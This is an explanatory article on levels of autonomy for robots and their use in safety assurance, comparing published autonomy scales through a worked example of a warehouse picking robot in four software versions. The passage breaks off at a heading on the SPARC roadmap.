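# Levels of autonomy for robots and their use in safety assurance

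## What autonomy levels and safety assurance are

An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much a machine does without a person's help. Engineers have drawn up such scales for cars, drones, spacecraft, medical equipment and factory robots. The best known, from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, has six levels for cars, from no automation to a car that needs no driver anywhere. Safety assurance is the work of giving people good grounds to believe that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers look for the ways the machine could hurt someone, build in functions that prevent that harm, test those functions, and present the results to whoever has to approve the machine.

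Anyone who has to buy, insure or approve a robot that will work near people has to deal with both autonomy levels and safety assurance. Most of the confusion over vocabulary comes from the terms automation, autonomy, capability and learning. Their meanings overlap, and autonomy is arguably a special case of automation, but a real machine can have some of these properties without the others.

### Automation, autonomy, capability and learning

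Automation is the broadest term. The international vocabulary standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) applies it to any process or system that works without human intervention under specified conditions. A welding robot in a car plant is one example. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers don't necessarily write out its exact motor commands in advance, because feedback control corrects the arm as it moves. But they have arranged the workplace so that the robot has no decisions to make. NASA scientist Fong (2018) makes a similar distinction in *Autonomous Systems*, where automation needs outside command, such as instructions planned beforehand, and a system can be automated without being autonomous.

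Autonomy adds decisions that the machine makes while it operates. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner. Vacuuming is the machine's function, and its autonomy is in deciding when and where to vacuum, which a person would otherwise do.

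A robot vacuum cleaner can do only a few things, so autonomy does not require wide capability. It does not require machine learning either. NASA's Curiosity rover, one of Fong's examples, drives itself from point to point on Mars using stereo vision and on-board path planning, which can both work without it. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) compare eleven autonomous systems, including a mine-inspection drone and Care-O-bot, a household assistant whose behaviour comes from groups of high-level rules. They list machine learning as "not central" for eight of the eleven, which is enough to show that autonomy can do without it. The share of such systems may well be lower in industry at large, because the cases come from a workshop with a strong interest in formal verification, and people who work in that field tend to favour rules.

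The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines autonomy much more strictly: a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Neither the Curiosity rover nor any ordinary warehouse robot meets this definition. Scales for cars and robots use the looser robotics meaning, because under the strict one almost every machine in service would be at the lowest level.

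Capability is what a machine can do, such as how much it can lift, what it can recognise and how many tasks it can take on. A highly capable machine can have no autonomy. A later draft of ISO's robotics vocabulary, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), lists bomb disposal, surgery and space station assembly as examples of teleoperation, in which a person at a remote site controls the robot's motion in real time. These jobs are demanding, but the person makes the decisions. A capability scale ranks what a machine can do, or how it produces its behaviour, without considering who supervises it. Capability scales are easy to confuse with autonomy scales because some frameworks combine the two. For example, LENS, described by Farrell and colleagues, rates autonomy as one of eight capabilities.

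*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the level of autonomy from its scope, meaning the range of functions that the machine performs autonomously. A vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids obstacles has a narrower scope than one that also schedules its cleaning around the household. Designers often have to choose between a higher level and a wider scope, because a wider job may include parts that the machine cannot do unaided.

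Learning means that a machine gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A machine can also learn without being autonomous. For example, when a person drives a robot arm by remote control, camera software may have learned to outline cartons on the operator's screen, but the person still decides every move. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey of robots and other physical systems that use AI, notes that more advanced machines may also intentionally operate under substantial human supervision.

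It also matters when the learning happens. Some systems learn before release and then stay fixed. Others go on training while they work, which ISO/IEC calls continuous learning. People often confuse this with plain adaptation, and a little notation helps. Roboticists call the rule that turns sensor readings and a goal into an action a policy, π. In a simplified form of the version in *Physical AI*,

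a = π(o, g)

where o stands for the sensor readings, g for the goal and a for the action. A robot that finds an aisle blocked and takes another has adapted: o changed, so a changed, while π stayed as it was. In continuous learning π itself changes, and the same readings with the same goal can produce a different action next month.

Some writers link autonomy to learning. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes autonomy proper as a capacity for independent decisions that usually leads a system to learn and to modify itself. This description fits the open-ended learning systems that the paper places at the highest level and acknowledges are remote from the needs of applied robotics, but it does not fit Curiosity or Care-O-bot. A safety assessor who relied on it would take a high autonomy level as a sign that a robot has learning software and a low level as a sign that it does not, and could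 be wrong in both cases.

### One picking robot in four versions

One example is a warehouse robot that collects orders by fetching cartons from shelves and putting them in a bin. It has an arm with a gripper, mounted on a wheeled base. ISO calls a robot built this way a mobile manipulator. The four versions of this robot differ only in software, so their reach, payload and weight are the same.

Version 1 repeats a path that a technician teaches it by guiding it through the positions it needs, either by hand or with a hand-held control unit. A laser scanner on its base scans the floor around it and stops the robot when something enters a set zone. Version 1 is a fixed-rule machine, meaning that its designers wrote its response to each sensor input.

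Version 2 plans its routes on a map. Programmers wrote the rules it uses to locate itself, choose a path and pick up each type of carton, but not the routes themselves.

In version 3, a learned policy takes over grasping and motion. The maker trains it on data, such as recordings of people operating similar arms, then tests and freezes it before delivery. Version 3 is therefore a trained and fixed system, whose behaviour stays the same until the maker issues a new version. Engineers cannot trace a particular movement, such as the gripper tilting to the left, to a specific line of code.

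Version 4 starts with the same policy but keeps adjusting it on site to shorten its cycle time, the time from one pick to the next. It is a self-optimising system, which means it changes its behaviour while in use to improve its performance on an objective. Two initially identical copies will probably behave differently after a few months in different warehouses.

| Version | A pallet blocks the aisle | A carton of unfamiliar shape arrives | Six months after delivery |
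| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The scanner trips and the robot waits until someone moves the pallet | The gripper closes at the taught position and may miss | Same path, unless a technician has taught a new one |
| 2 | The planner finds another route | The robot picks it only if a programmed rule covers it | Same rules, different routes |
| 3 | The policy steers round it, if the training data prepared it for that | The policy tries a grasp that suited similar shapes in training | Same policy, unless the maker has issued a new one |
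| 4 | The policy steers round it, perhaps faster and closer than it did at first | The policy tries a grasp and adjusts itself after a failure | A different policy, which nobody tested before delivery |

All four versions are automated, but whether version 1 is autonomous depends on the definition. ISO's definition of a robot requires a degree of autonomy, and version 1 does sense its surroundings and stop unaided. Fong would probably call it plain automation. All four versions ship with the same scanner and the same stop. Whether the learned software in versions 3 and 4 may take over any of the sensing or stopping is a separate design choice, and it is important for approval.

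### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a possible source of harm. The picking robot's hazards include an arm that can strike someone's head, a base that can crush a foot, and a carton that can fall from the top shelf. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same arm poses more risk in an aisle full of human pickers than behind a fence.

A safety function is one whose failure would increase the risk of harm. One example is stopping when a person comes near, which ISO calls a protective stop. The robot stops moving to protect people, and the controller keeps its place in the program so that the robot can restart easily. Another example is holding the arm to a reduced speed, 250 millimetres per second in ISO's draft, while a technician stands beside it. Choosing the quickest order in which to collect cartons is not a safety function, because a failure usually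 results in a late parcel. The distinction is based on safety criticality, which measures how bad the consequences are if a function fails, given how often people are exposed and what chance they have of avoiding harm.

An integrity level is the grade of reliability and engineering rigour that a standard requires of a safety function. Machinery engineers use performance levels or safety integrity levels (SIL), and car engineers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL). The picking robot's stop needs a higher integrity level if nothing else keeps the arm away from people. Integrity levels have no direct connection with autonomy levels. An integrity level applies to one safety function, and version 1 of the robot may need as high a level for its stop as version 4 does.

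A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For version 1, the argument might be that the robot will not run into a person because its scanner detects a leg at a greater distance than the robot needs to stop. The evidence would be the robot's stopping distances with a full load and the scanner's failure rate. The argument holds only within the operating conditions, which are the places, speeds and tasks for which the engineers designed the function. It also has to cover the fallback, which is whatever brings the robot to a safe state when the automation fails or leaves those conditions, and the person or company responsible for the fallback.

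*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, from fields including nuclear power, rail, shipping and aviation. The evidence these bodies hope to find in such a document includes explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, coverage of both normal and fallback modes, guarantees that operators can intervene, and tests showing that the AI and the safety systems are independent of each other. Most of this applies to version 1 as well, but the independence tests matter only from version 3 on, where a learned policy moves the arm and the assessor wants to know that a fault in the policy cannot disable the stop.

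Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. Certification bodies use standards for guidance. Third-party assessment is an examination by an organisation that neither makes nor buys the robot. The law lets makers of much machinery check and declare conformity themselves, but six categories of product need a third party, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the EU's machinery law. These include vehicle servicing lifts and safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Under the EU regulation itself, software can be a safety component. Learned software that decides when the picking robot stops could therefore need third-party assessment, while learned software that only chooses how to grip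 a carton might not. The description of the machine-learning category does not mention autonomy levels.

### The question for the assessor

An assessor can at least learn from a robot's autonomy level whether the safety case may rely on an operator to catch mistakes. On the scale that Fisher and colleagues use, partial autonomy means that an operator must watch and be ready to intervene immediately, while high autonomy means that the operator may leave the system alone under certain circumstances.

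The level is much less informative about the machine. Versions 2, 3 and 4 can each work a whole shift without an operator, so a scale of human involvement would probably put all three at the same level, but the evidence for them is very different. Farrell and colleagues, who regard the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, note that rule-based approaches are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better. An assessor can read version 2's rules but has to rely mainly on test results for version 3. Even last month's test results may not apply to version 4, because the robot may have changed since then.

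## How autonomy scales are built

Versions 2, 3 and 4 of the picking robot share a level because the scale ranks human involvement, but other scales rank other things. Whoever builds a scale has to decide what to rank (a whole machine, one of its functions or a task), by which property, how many levels to use, where to set the boundaries and who assigns the level. The best-known scales differ on nearly all of these points, mainly because their builders designed them for different purposes. An assessor therefore has to know which scale "Level 4" belongs to in order to interpret it.

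### What the scale ranks, and by which property

Most later scales descend from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how a person and a computer can share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody at the time could build an underwater robot that worked entirely alone, so the practical aim was supervisory control, in which a computer handles short stretches of work while a person watches from a distance and occasionally steps in or gives it new instructions.

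In an experimental system at MIT from the same period, the operator took a nut off a bolt by placing the arm on the nut, recording the position and pressing buttons for a series of commands: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm met resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the thread and the computer ran the cycle again. When the nut came free, the operator got control back.

Sheridan and Verplank ranked a single decision within work of this kind. Their ten levels, in paraphrase, are:

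| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Carries out what the person has already decided |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Suggests one option, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards |
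| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if it judges that necessary |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone |

Up to Level 6, the levels differ in who chooses the action and who has the final say. From Level 7 to Level 9, the computer has already acted, and the levels differ only in what the person is told about it. The original table is three pages long, and most later authors print a condensed version that words the lower levels differently. In the common short form, the computer narrows the choice to a few options at Level 3 and suggests a single one only at Level 4. Citations of a level from this scale should therefore include its wording as well as its number.

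Twenty-two years later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the scale up in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They give separate levels to four stages of handling information: acquiring it, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Each stage runs from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have high automation at some stages and low automation at others. For example, version 2 of the picking robot has low automation at the decision stage and high automation at the other three when it meets a carton that none of its rules covers. Its cameras scan the carton and its software works out the dimensions, both without help. An operator at a screen then chooses the grasp, and the arm performs it.

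The model of Parasuraman and colleagues is meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far. Designers first consider the effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, over-reliance on the machine and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision. Parasuraman and colleagues put the person first because they think automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The operator who used to pick cartons now approves grasps on a screen, which is a different job with different risks of error.

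Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, rank a robot at a particular task. They divide the task into sensing, planning and acting, and record whether the person, the robot or both do each part. Their ten levels are:

1. Manual work, with no part for the robot.
2. Teleoperation.
3. Assisted teleoperation, in which the robot may, for example, steer away from an obstacle that the operator is about to hit.
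4. Batch processing, in which the person plans and the robot executes.
5. Decision support, in which both draw up plans and the person picks one.
6. Shared control with human initiative, in which the person steps in if the robot has difficulty.
7. Shared control with robot initiative, in which the robot asks for help.
8. Executive control, in which the person gives only a general goal.
9. Supervisory control, in which the robot does everything while the person monitors it and can override it.
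10. Full autonomy.

Beer and colleagues also give steps for choosing a level. The designer starts with the task, then considers which parts of it the robot should do and to what extent it can do them. The choice also depends on the consequences of an error, who would be accountable for it and how complicated the surroundings are. The designer then checks how the chosen level affects the people involved, such as their workload and their trust in the robot. For the picking robot, a bad grasp on a box of towels would do little harm, so the designer might let the robot plan the grasp alone. If the carton holds acid, the designer might give the same robot a lower level and have a person confirm each grasp.

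Both of these scales leave out how hard the task is. Crossing a busy loading bay without help is harder than crossing an empty hall, although the operator does nothing in either case. A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to account for this in ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which combines mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, point out that ALFUS uses "level of autonomy" for human independence alone but treats autonomy itself as a function of all three factors, so two people can cite ALFUS correctly and mean different things.

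Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), starts from the difficulty of the job. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals G under a set of uncertainties U if it can achieve all of G in the presence of all of U without outside intervention. The level L is then a product:

L = (measure of G) × (measure of U)

A driverless airport train and a driverless car may both carry people from one point to another, but the train runs on a closed track while the car has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other vehicles. A scale that accounts for the difficulty of the environment would therefore rank the car well above the train, whereas a scale of human involvement would rank them together.

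Some comparisons of this kind need no numbers. If one picking robot can handle every condition that another can, and wet floors too, it ranks higher however anyone measures uncertainty. But if one robot can handle wet floors and the other dim light, someone has to decide how much weight to give each condition, because the formula takes those weights as inputs.

Antsaklis also deliberately leaves out how a system reaches its goals. Versions 2 and 3 of the picking robot would rank equally if they filled the same orders under the same disturbances, even though one follows written rules and the other a learned policy. Other scales, by contrast, rank machines by how they learn.

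### How many steps, and where one ends

Builders of autonomy scales put steps where they need detail, so a scale with more steps is not necessarily finer throughout. Beer and colleagues, who study human-robot interaction, use most of their steps for arrangements in which a person and a robot share the work. Gyagenda and Roth chart six levels for machines with an outside operator and four for machines without one. They then merge the first six into a single Level 0 because they want to measure only full autonomy.

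The boundaries between levels matter more than the number of levels. A good boundary is one that two independent observers would draw in the same place after watching the machine. The boundary between Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale comes close, because an observer only has to see whether the computer acts when the person does nothing. At Level 5 it does not act, and at Level 6 it does. There is still some room for argument, since an arrangement in which one operator supervises eight picking robots and has two seconds to object to each grasp is nominally Level 6 but something like Level 7 in practice.

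Other boundaries are much worse. Gyagenda and Roth cite a review by Clothier, Williams and Perez that tried ten frameworks on six unmanned aircraft. Only four could classify all six, and only one could do so without ambiguity. Even that one did not distinguish among aircraft that work unsupervised, aircraft that work under supervision, and aircraft that a pilot flies entirely by remote control. It is therefore almost useless to an assessor who wants to know whether a person is watching.

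The order of the levels can also be doubtful. Beer and colleagues place supervisory control, in which a person monitors the robot continuously, above executive control, in which the person sets a goal and the robot pursues it on its own. This order makes sense if the scale measures how much of the planning the robot does, but the two levels should probably be swapped if it measures how much human attention the robot needs.

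### Who assigns the level

A designer, a manufacturer or a tester can assign a robot's level of autonomy, and the level means something different in each case. Beer and colleagues have the designer choose the level, possibly before the robot exists, so it describes what is planned. Manufacturers assign SAE levels to their own vehicles, so an SAE level is the manufacturer's declaration about the design. Gyagenda and Roth object that such a declaration does not show how well a vehicle performs compared with others at the same level. They want the level to be based on a test against requirements set by a manufacturer or a regulator.

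Testing has its own problems when companies know what will be counted. For self-driving cars, California adopted the disengagement rate, which measures how often the automation hands over to a driver or a driver takes over. Gyagenda and Roth object that a company can improve its rate by choosing easy routes, quiet hours and good weather. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Similarly, if the maker of a warehouse robot had to report operator interventions per thousand picks, it could lower the number by sending awkward cartons elsewhere.

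### Why Level 4 is not twice Level 2

Most autonomy levels are ordinal, which means that the numbers only give an order. Places in a race are also ordinal, so the runner who came fourth did not necessarily take twice as long as the runner who came second. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, so averages make sense. A ratio scale, such as kilograms, also has a zero that means none of the quantity, which is necessary for "twice as much" to make sense.

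The definitions of autonomy levels don't make the steps between them equal. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer gains the power to carry out an action between Levels 4 and 5, while the only change between Levels 8 and 9 is who decides whether it sends a message. No unit exists for measuring these steps or comparing their sizes. Renumbering the ten levels 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and so on, in the same order, would lose no information, but it would greatly change an average of levels.

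This problem is easy to miss in combined scores because they look like ordinary arithmetic. An assessor might score two robots from 0 to 10 on each of the three ALFUS factors, then average each robot's scores. One robot is a remote-controlled arm that clears collapsed shelving after an accident. The other is version 2 of the picking robot, working alone in a tidy, fenced aisle.

| Robot | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Average |
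| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote-controlled arm | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Version 2 in a fenced aisle | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

Both robots score 5, but their safety cases would have almost nothing in common. To operate safely, the arm needs a skilled operator and a radio link that doesn't drop out, while Version 2 needs the fence and a fallback that works when nobody is there.

The tie depends on how the assessor combines the scores and how the scale is divided into steps. If the assessor multiplies the scores instead of averaging them, the arm gets 49 and version 2 gets 81. If a committee instead merges steps 2 and 3 because they are too hard to tell apart, every higher step moves down by one. The arm then scores 6, 6 and 1, and version 2 scores 2, 2 and 8. The arm now has the higher average, 4.3 against 4, although neither robot has changed.

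Gyagenda and Roth describe the combined ALFUS measure as a ratio scale, but they also write that its metrics lack the quantitative interpretation needed for mathematical analysis. If that criticism is right, the combined measure is not a ratio scale, because multiplying or averaging ordinal scores does not turn them into quantities.

### An attempt at a ratio scale

Some quantities connected with autonomy do have a ratio scale. An early proposal from 1991 rated a robot by how few commands it needed from its operator and how little data it sent back for interpretation. Data traffic has a true zero, and half as many bits is half as much data. But as Gyagenda and Roth note, the method treats all commands as equally important, which is generally true only for very simple tasks. One command to stop can matter more than a thousand camera adjustments. The proposal measures communication on a ratio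 scale, and using it to rate autonomy requires assuming that autonomy follows from communication.

Gyagenda and Roth's own attempt measures performance. They list the capabilities that a task requires, and for each one somebody sets the largest error and the longest response time that the task allows. A machine that meets these requirements in only some of its surroundings gets a lower level, and one that meets them everywhere gets the top level, 4. They then calculate a "degree of autonomy", which measures how far the machine exceeds the minimum. For capability *i*, they divide the allowed variance of the error by the actual variance to get a reliability, Rᵢ, and the allowed response time by the actual one to get a responsiveness, Tᵢ. With n capabilities of equal importance,

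degree of autonomy = n² ÷ Σ [1 ÷ (Rᵢ × Tᵢ)]

If every capability only just meets its requirements, every Rᵢ and Tᵢ equals 1 and the result is n. Any margin raises it.

In one example, an imaginary world has only motorways and built-up areas, and driving involves seven capabilities, including heading control, object detection and local path planning. Car A meets all the motorway requirements but is not accurate enough for the narrower lanes and tighter bends of built-up areas, so it gets Level 2. Car B meets the requirements in both and gets Level 4. But on motorways, the only place where both cars are allowed to drive themselves, A has a higher degree of autonomy than B (27.5 versus 23.5).

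The formula gives the most weight to the weakest capability. In the published figures, B's weakest is control of its sideways speed, at 1.0 kilometre per hour against a limit of exactly 1.0, and this accounts for nearly half of the sum in the denominator of B's score. B keeps its position along the road to within 0.15 metres where the motorway limit is 1.40, but this large margin hardly affects the score. If a regulator tightened the limit on sideways speed even slightly, B would fail on motorways and lose its Level 4.

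A scale is a ratio scale only if the ratios between its scores are meaningful. Here the ratio depends on the choice of error statistic, which has nothing to do with either car. With variances in the formula, A is 17 per cent "more autonomous" than B on motorways. With standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances and an equally ordinary measure of error, the scores are about 17.1 and 16.6, and A's lead is 3 per cent. The scale also has no natural zero, since a car that just qualifies scores 7 and the minimum for a task with four capabilities would be 4.

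The levels themselves stay ordinal. Gyagenda and Roth initially call them ordinal but call them interval-scale in their conclusion, although nothing in the definitions makes the steps equal. Even the order is open to question, because Level 2 is for machines that are accurate enough in only some surroundings, Level 3 is for machines that are fast enough in only some surroundings, and it is not obvious which limitation is worse.

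The method also assumes that capabilities are independent of one another and run at the same time, that errors follow a normal distribution, that the requirements of the surroundings are known, and that the automation is always available. Gyagenda and Roth acknowledge that these assumptions may be impractical in some applications. The picking robot would probably violate at least two of them. If it uses one camera both to locate itself and to detect cartons, a dirty lens degrades both capabilities at once. A gripper that is accurate to a millimetre on almost every pick may also occasionally seize the edge of the shelf, and these rare errors, which matter most for safety, are far larger than a normal distribution would predict.

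The allowed error, actual error and response time of each capability are still very useful to an assessor. The last step, which turns seven pairs of measurements into one number called autonomy, loses most of the information.

### One number for many functions and moments

In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the Department of Defense abandon the debate over definitions of levels. The board thought people had misread Sheridan's levels to mean that a whole vehicle operates at a single level and that each level is a harder stage of development than the one below. A mission consists of functions that change as it goes on, many of them running at once, and each can have its own division of labour between person and computer. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues quote the board's reasoning at length in *The Seven Deadly Myths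 of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013).

The picking robot can operate at three levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale within a minute. Suppose that version 2 chooses its own routes and records them in a log that nobody reads unless there is a complaint, which is Level 8. When no rule covers a carton, it proposes a grasp and waits for the operator's approval, which is Level 5. When someone walks into the scanner's zone, it stops at once and lights a lamp, which is Level 7. At night, when nobody is at the screen, the robot leaves unfamiliar cartons on the shelf, so the division of labour changes with the shift although the software stays the same.

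It is unclear what number the whole robot should get. The highest, 8, describes only the route planning, and an average of the three would be meaningless. The ranking also does not follow safety criticality. The stop is the function that protects people, and it ranks below route planning only because it has a lamp.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that autonomy has at least two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the reverse over-trust, when a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify. Over-trust is more worrying for a safety assessor. Version 3 of the picking robot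 would be an example if its owner let it work unsupervised on cartons unlike any in its training data. A single autonomy level cannot reveal this mismatch, because it might reflect either the robot's freedom or its ability.

They also object, less convincingly, that levels encourage the idea that a machine can take over a human activity without changing anything else. The warning is fair, but Parasuraman and colleagues gave it too while proposing their own levels, so using levels does not require making that mistake. The complaint that levels give designers too little guidance is stronger. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of the types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. This is a reason for caution when using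 the four-stage model to predict how an operator will perform, but it matters less if the model is used only to record who does what.

Defenders of short scales usually say they are for communication and rules, where people need a few categories they can remember. Regulators and standards writers have long found them convenient. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard for human factors, lists levels of automation from high to low. Rules also require much less of a scale than measurement does. The rule "Above Level 5, a trained supervisor must be on site" works with purely ordinal levels, because it depends only on whether a function is above Level 5, not on how far above.

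This defence withstands most of the Defense Science Board's criticism, which was directed mainly at using levels as a roadmap for development. But it holds only if the scale ranks the property that the rule is about. A rule about supervision can use the line between Levels 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the person loses the chance to stop an action before it happens. It would make no sense for a rule about injuries to separate Levels 8 and 9, because the robot is equally dangerous at both.

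The level must also apply to a function under stated operating conditions, not to the robot as a whole. An assessor can check "Level 8 for route choice, in aisles 1 to 12, during the day shift". "A Level 8 robot" is easier to remember, but it does not specify whether anyone approves the robot's grasps. Some schemes record several properties side by side for the same reason.

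## Rating a robot by how it is controlled and how it learns

Some scales rank robots by how they produce their behaviour, with written rules or direct human control at the bottom and learning at the top. One of the newest comes from the chip designer Arm. Takahashi (2026), in *Robotics Capability Framework*, describes it as a manifesto from Arm's chief architect, Richard Grisenthwaite. According to *Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5* (2026), by the Polish technology site Spider's Web, the scale's six levels run from RL0, for robots that react by simple rules, to RL5, for robots that improve their own strategies.

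This order is easy to remember and roughly follows the history of robotics. But it combines how the robot acquired its behaviour with whether that behaviour can still change after delivery, and an assessor needs to know these separately. Four earlier schemes handle these two facts in different ways, and they do not all classify the picking robot the same way.

### Kolhar's control levels

Atharv Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, proposed five control levels in *Standardizing Robot Control Levels* (2026). Kolhar objects that the SAE driving levels rank the driver's attention and responsibilities and give too little weight to the control method inside the machine. In a later article, *We know how to build smarter robots* (2026), Kolhar adds the testing each level needs.

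| Level | Where the behaviour comes from | Testing that Kolhar advises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A person drives the robot by remote control | Conventional tests, including runs with the real control hardware connected to a simulation |
| 1 | The robot imitates recorded demonstrations | The same, plus deliberate tests outside the training data |
| 2 | The robot notices when it is unsure, pauses, asks a person for a correction and learns from it | Separate tests of the uncertainty detection and of the learning update, with a log of every correction |
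| 3 | The robot learns by trial and error and marks its own attempts as successes or failures | Formal verification of limits on the learning process, and simulations of rare situations before any real use |
| 4 | The robot treats each task as an optimisation problem and solves it by reinforcement learning | Large numbers of randomised and hostile simulations, and a specification of what the robot must never do |

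At Level 1, the usual method is behaviour cloning, in which software learns to reproduce what a person did in each recorded situation. The resulting behaviour is often brittle, and a different floor texture or an object at an unfamiliar angle can make the robot fail. Kolhar therefore wants testers to deliberately look for the limits of what the training data covers.

Level 2 uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which the software infers a person's goal from a correction. The robot may have high confidence in a wrong choice and so never request help, or it may request help and learn the wrong lesson. For example, if an operator rejects a grasp on a blue carton because the lid is torn, the robot might learn to avoid blue cartons.

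From Level 3 on, the robot keeps changing its own policy, so testers are no longer testing a finished product. Kolhar thinks the hardest part of testing at Level 3 is agreeing in advance what safe exploration means for the particular robot. At Level 4, the robot tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Kolhar considers it impossible to list every case at this level. The robot may find solutions that no person would have demonstrated.

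The testing advice is the most useful part of the scheme, but the table matches it to the levels too neatly. A Level 1 policy that works from camera images can also meet far more situations than anyone could list, so it probably needs statistical testing as much as a Level 4 policy does. If a maker trains a policy by reinforcement learning and freezes it before delivery, the policy does not learn on site, so nobody has to prove that such learning is safe.

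The scale also has a gap. No level fits a robot whose behaviour programmers wrote, although many factory robots work that way.

### Levels A0 to A3

Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, combine user intervention with the ability to learn. The three researchers, from TH Ingolstadt, TU Munich and VU Amsterdam, define four levels:

- A0, non-autonomous: the user has to give input all the time, as with a robot under remote control.
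- A1, intermittent autonomous: the system works alone between inputs, like a robotic vacuum cleaner that occasionally gets stuck.
- A2, eventually autonomous: the system needs less and less input until it needs none, like a vacuum cleaner that learns how to move on different floors.
- A3, fully autonomous: the system needs no input beyond its initial goals.

They also give mathematical definitions. In a simplified notation, time passes in steps, u(t) is the user's input at step t, and ∅ means no input:

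- A0: u(t) ≠ ∅ for every t
- A1: steps with input and steps without it both keep recurring, however long the system runs
- A2: there is a time T such that u(t) = ∅ for every t after T
- A3: u(t) = ∅ for every t

The definitions leave out learning, although it is prominent in the verbal descriptions. An alarm clock that somebody sets once, or never, therefore qualifies for A2 or A3. Kugele and colleagues acknowledge this and add that such systems are less complex and sophisticated than the ones they have in mind.

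A1 is extremely broad. It includes both a machine that needs input every two minutes and one that needs it every million minutes, or about once in 1.9 years. Kugele and colleagues therefore suggest a finer measure within A1:

α = (steps without user input) ÷ (all steps)

The closer α is to 1, the more autonomous the system, but the result depends on the length of a step. Suppose that version 2 of the picking robot asks its operator about an unfamiliar carton 12 times in an eight-hour shift, and each answer takes up one step. With one-minute steps, α is 468 ÷ 480, or 0.975. With one-second steps, it is about 0.9996. Two makers could compare their figures only if they used the same step length, and even then a tap on "approve" would count the same as a difficult rescue. Kugele and colleagues leave open how to weigh inputs by their content.

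A2 has a more serious problem for an assessor, because its definition covers all future time. If version 4 hasn't called the operator for six months, it probably needs little help with the current stock. But this doesn't prove that the robot has reached A2, because it might still need help with cartons from a new supplier.

### Levels IR-L0 to IR-L4

In *A Survey*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose five levels for embodied AI, which is AI that acts through a physical body. They mainly have humanoid robots in mind and hope the levels will help with regulation and safety assessment. Each level combines autonomy, task difficulty, the ability to cope with different surroundings, and social understanding.

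An IR-L0 robot, such as a welding robot, follows a program or an operator's commands with almost no sensing. IR-L1 robots, such as simple cleaning and reception robots, have basic sensors and react according to rules. An IR-L2 robot can map its surroundings, plan a path and switch between tasks, but still needs human supervision. IR-L3 robots use deep learning and reinforcement learning to make decisions in complex surroundings. They also recognise emotions, so a care robot can comfort an elderly patient. An IR-L4 robot, which requires artificial general intelligence, can work anywhere without help and has ethical reasoning that keeps developing.

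The picking robot does not fit this combination well. Version 3 has the kind of learned control that Long and colleagues expect at IR-L3, but it cannot recognise emotions and does not need to. Long and colleagues give no rule for rating a robot whose four factors belong at different levels. Rating by the lowest factor puts all four versions at IR-L0, because none has any social understanding, while rating by the highest puts version 3 at IR-L3.

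IR-L0 also covers both remote control and fixed programs, so someone reading the label in a purchase document cannot tell whether a skilled operator makes every decision or no operator is present.

### Decisional autonomy and adaptability in the SPARC roadmap

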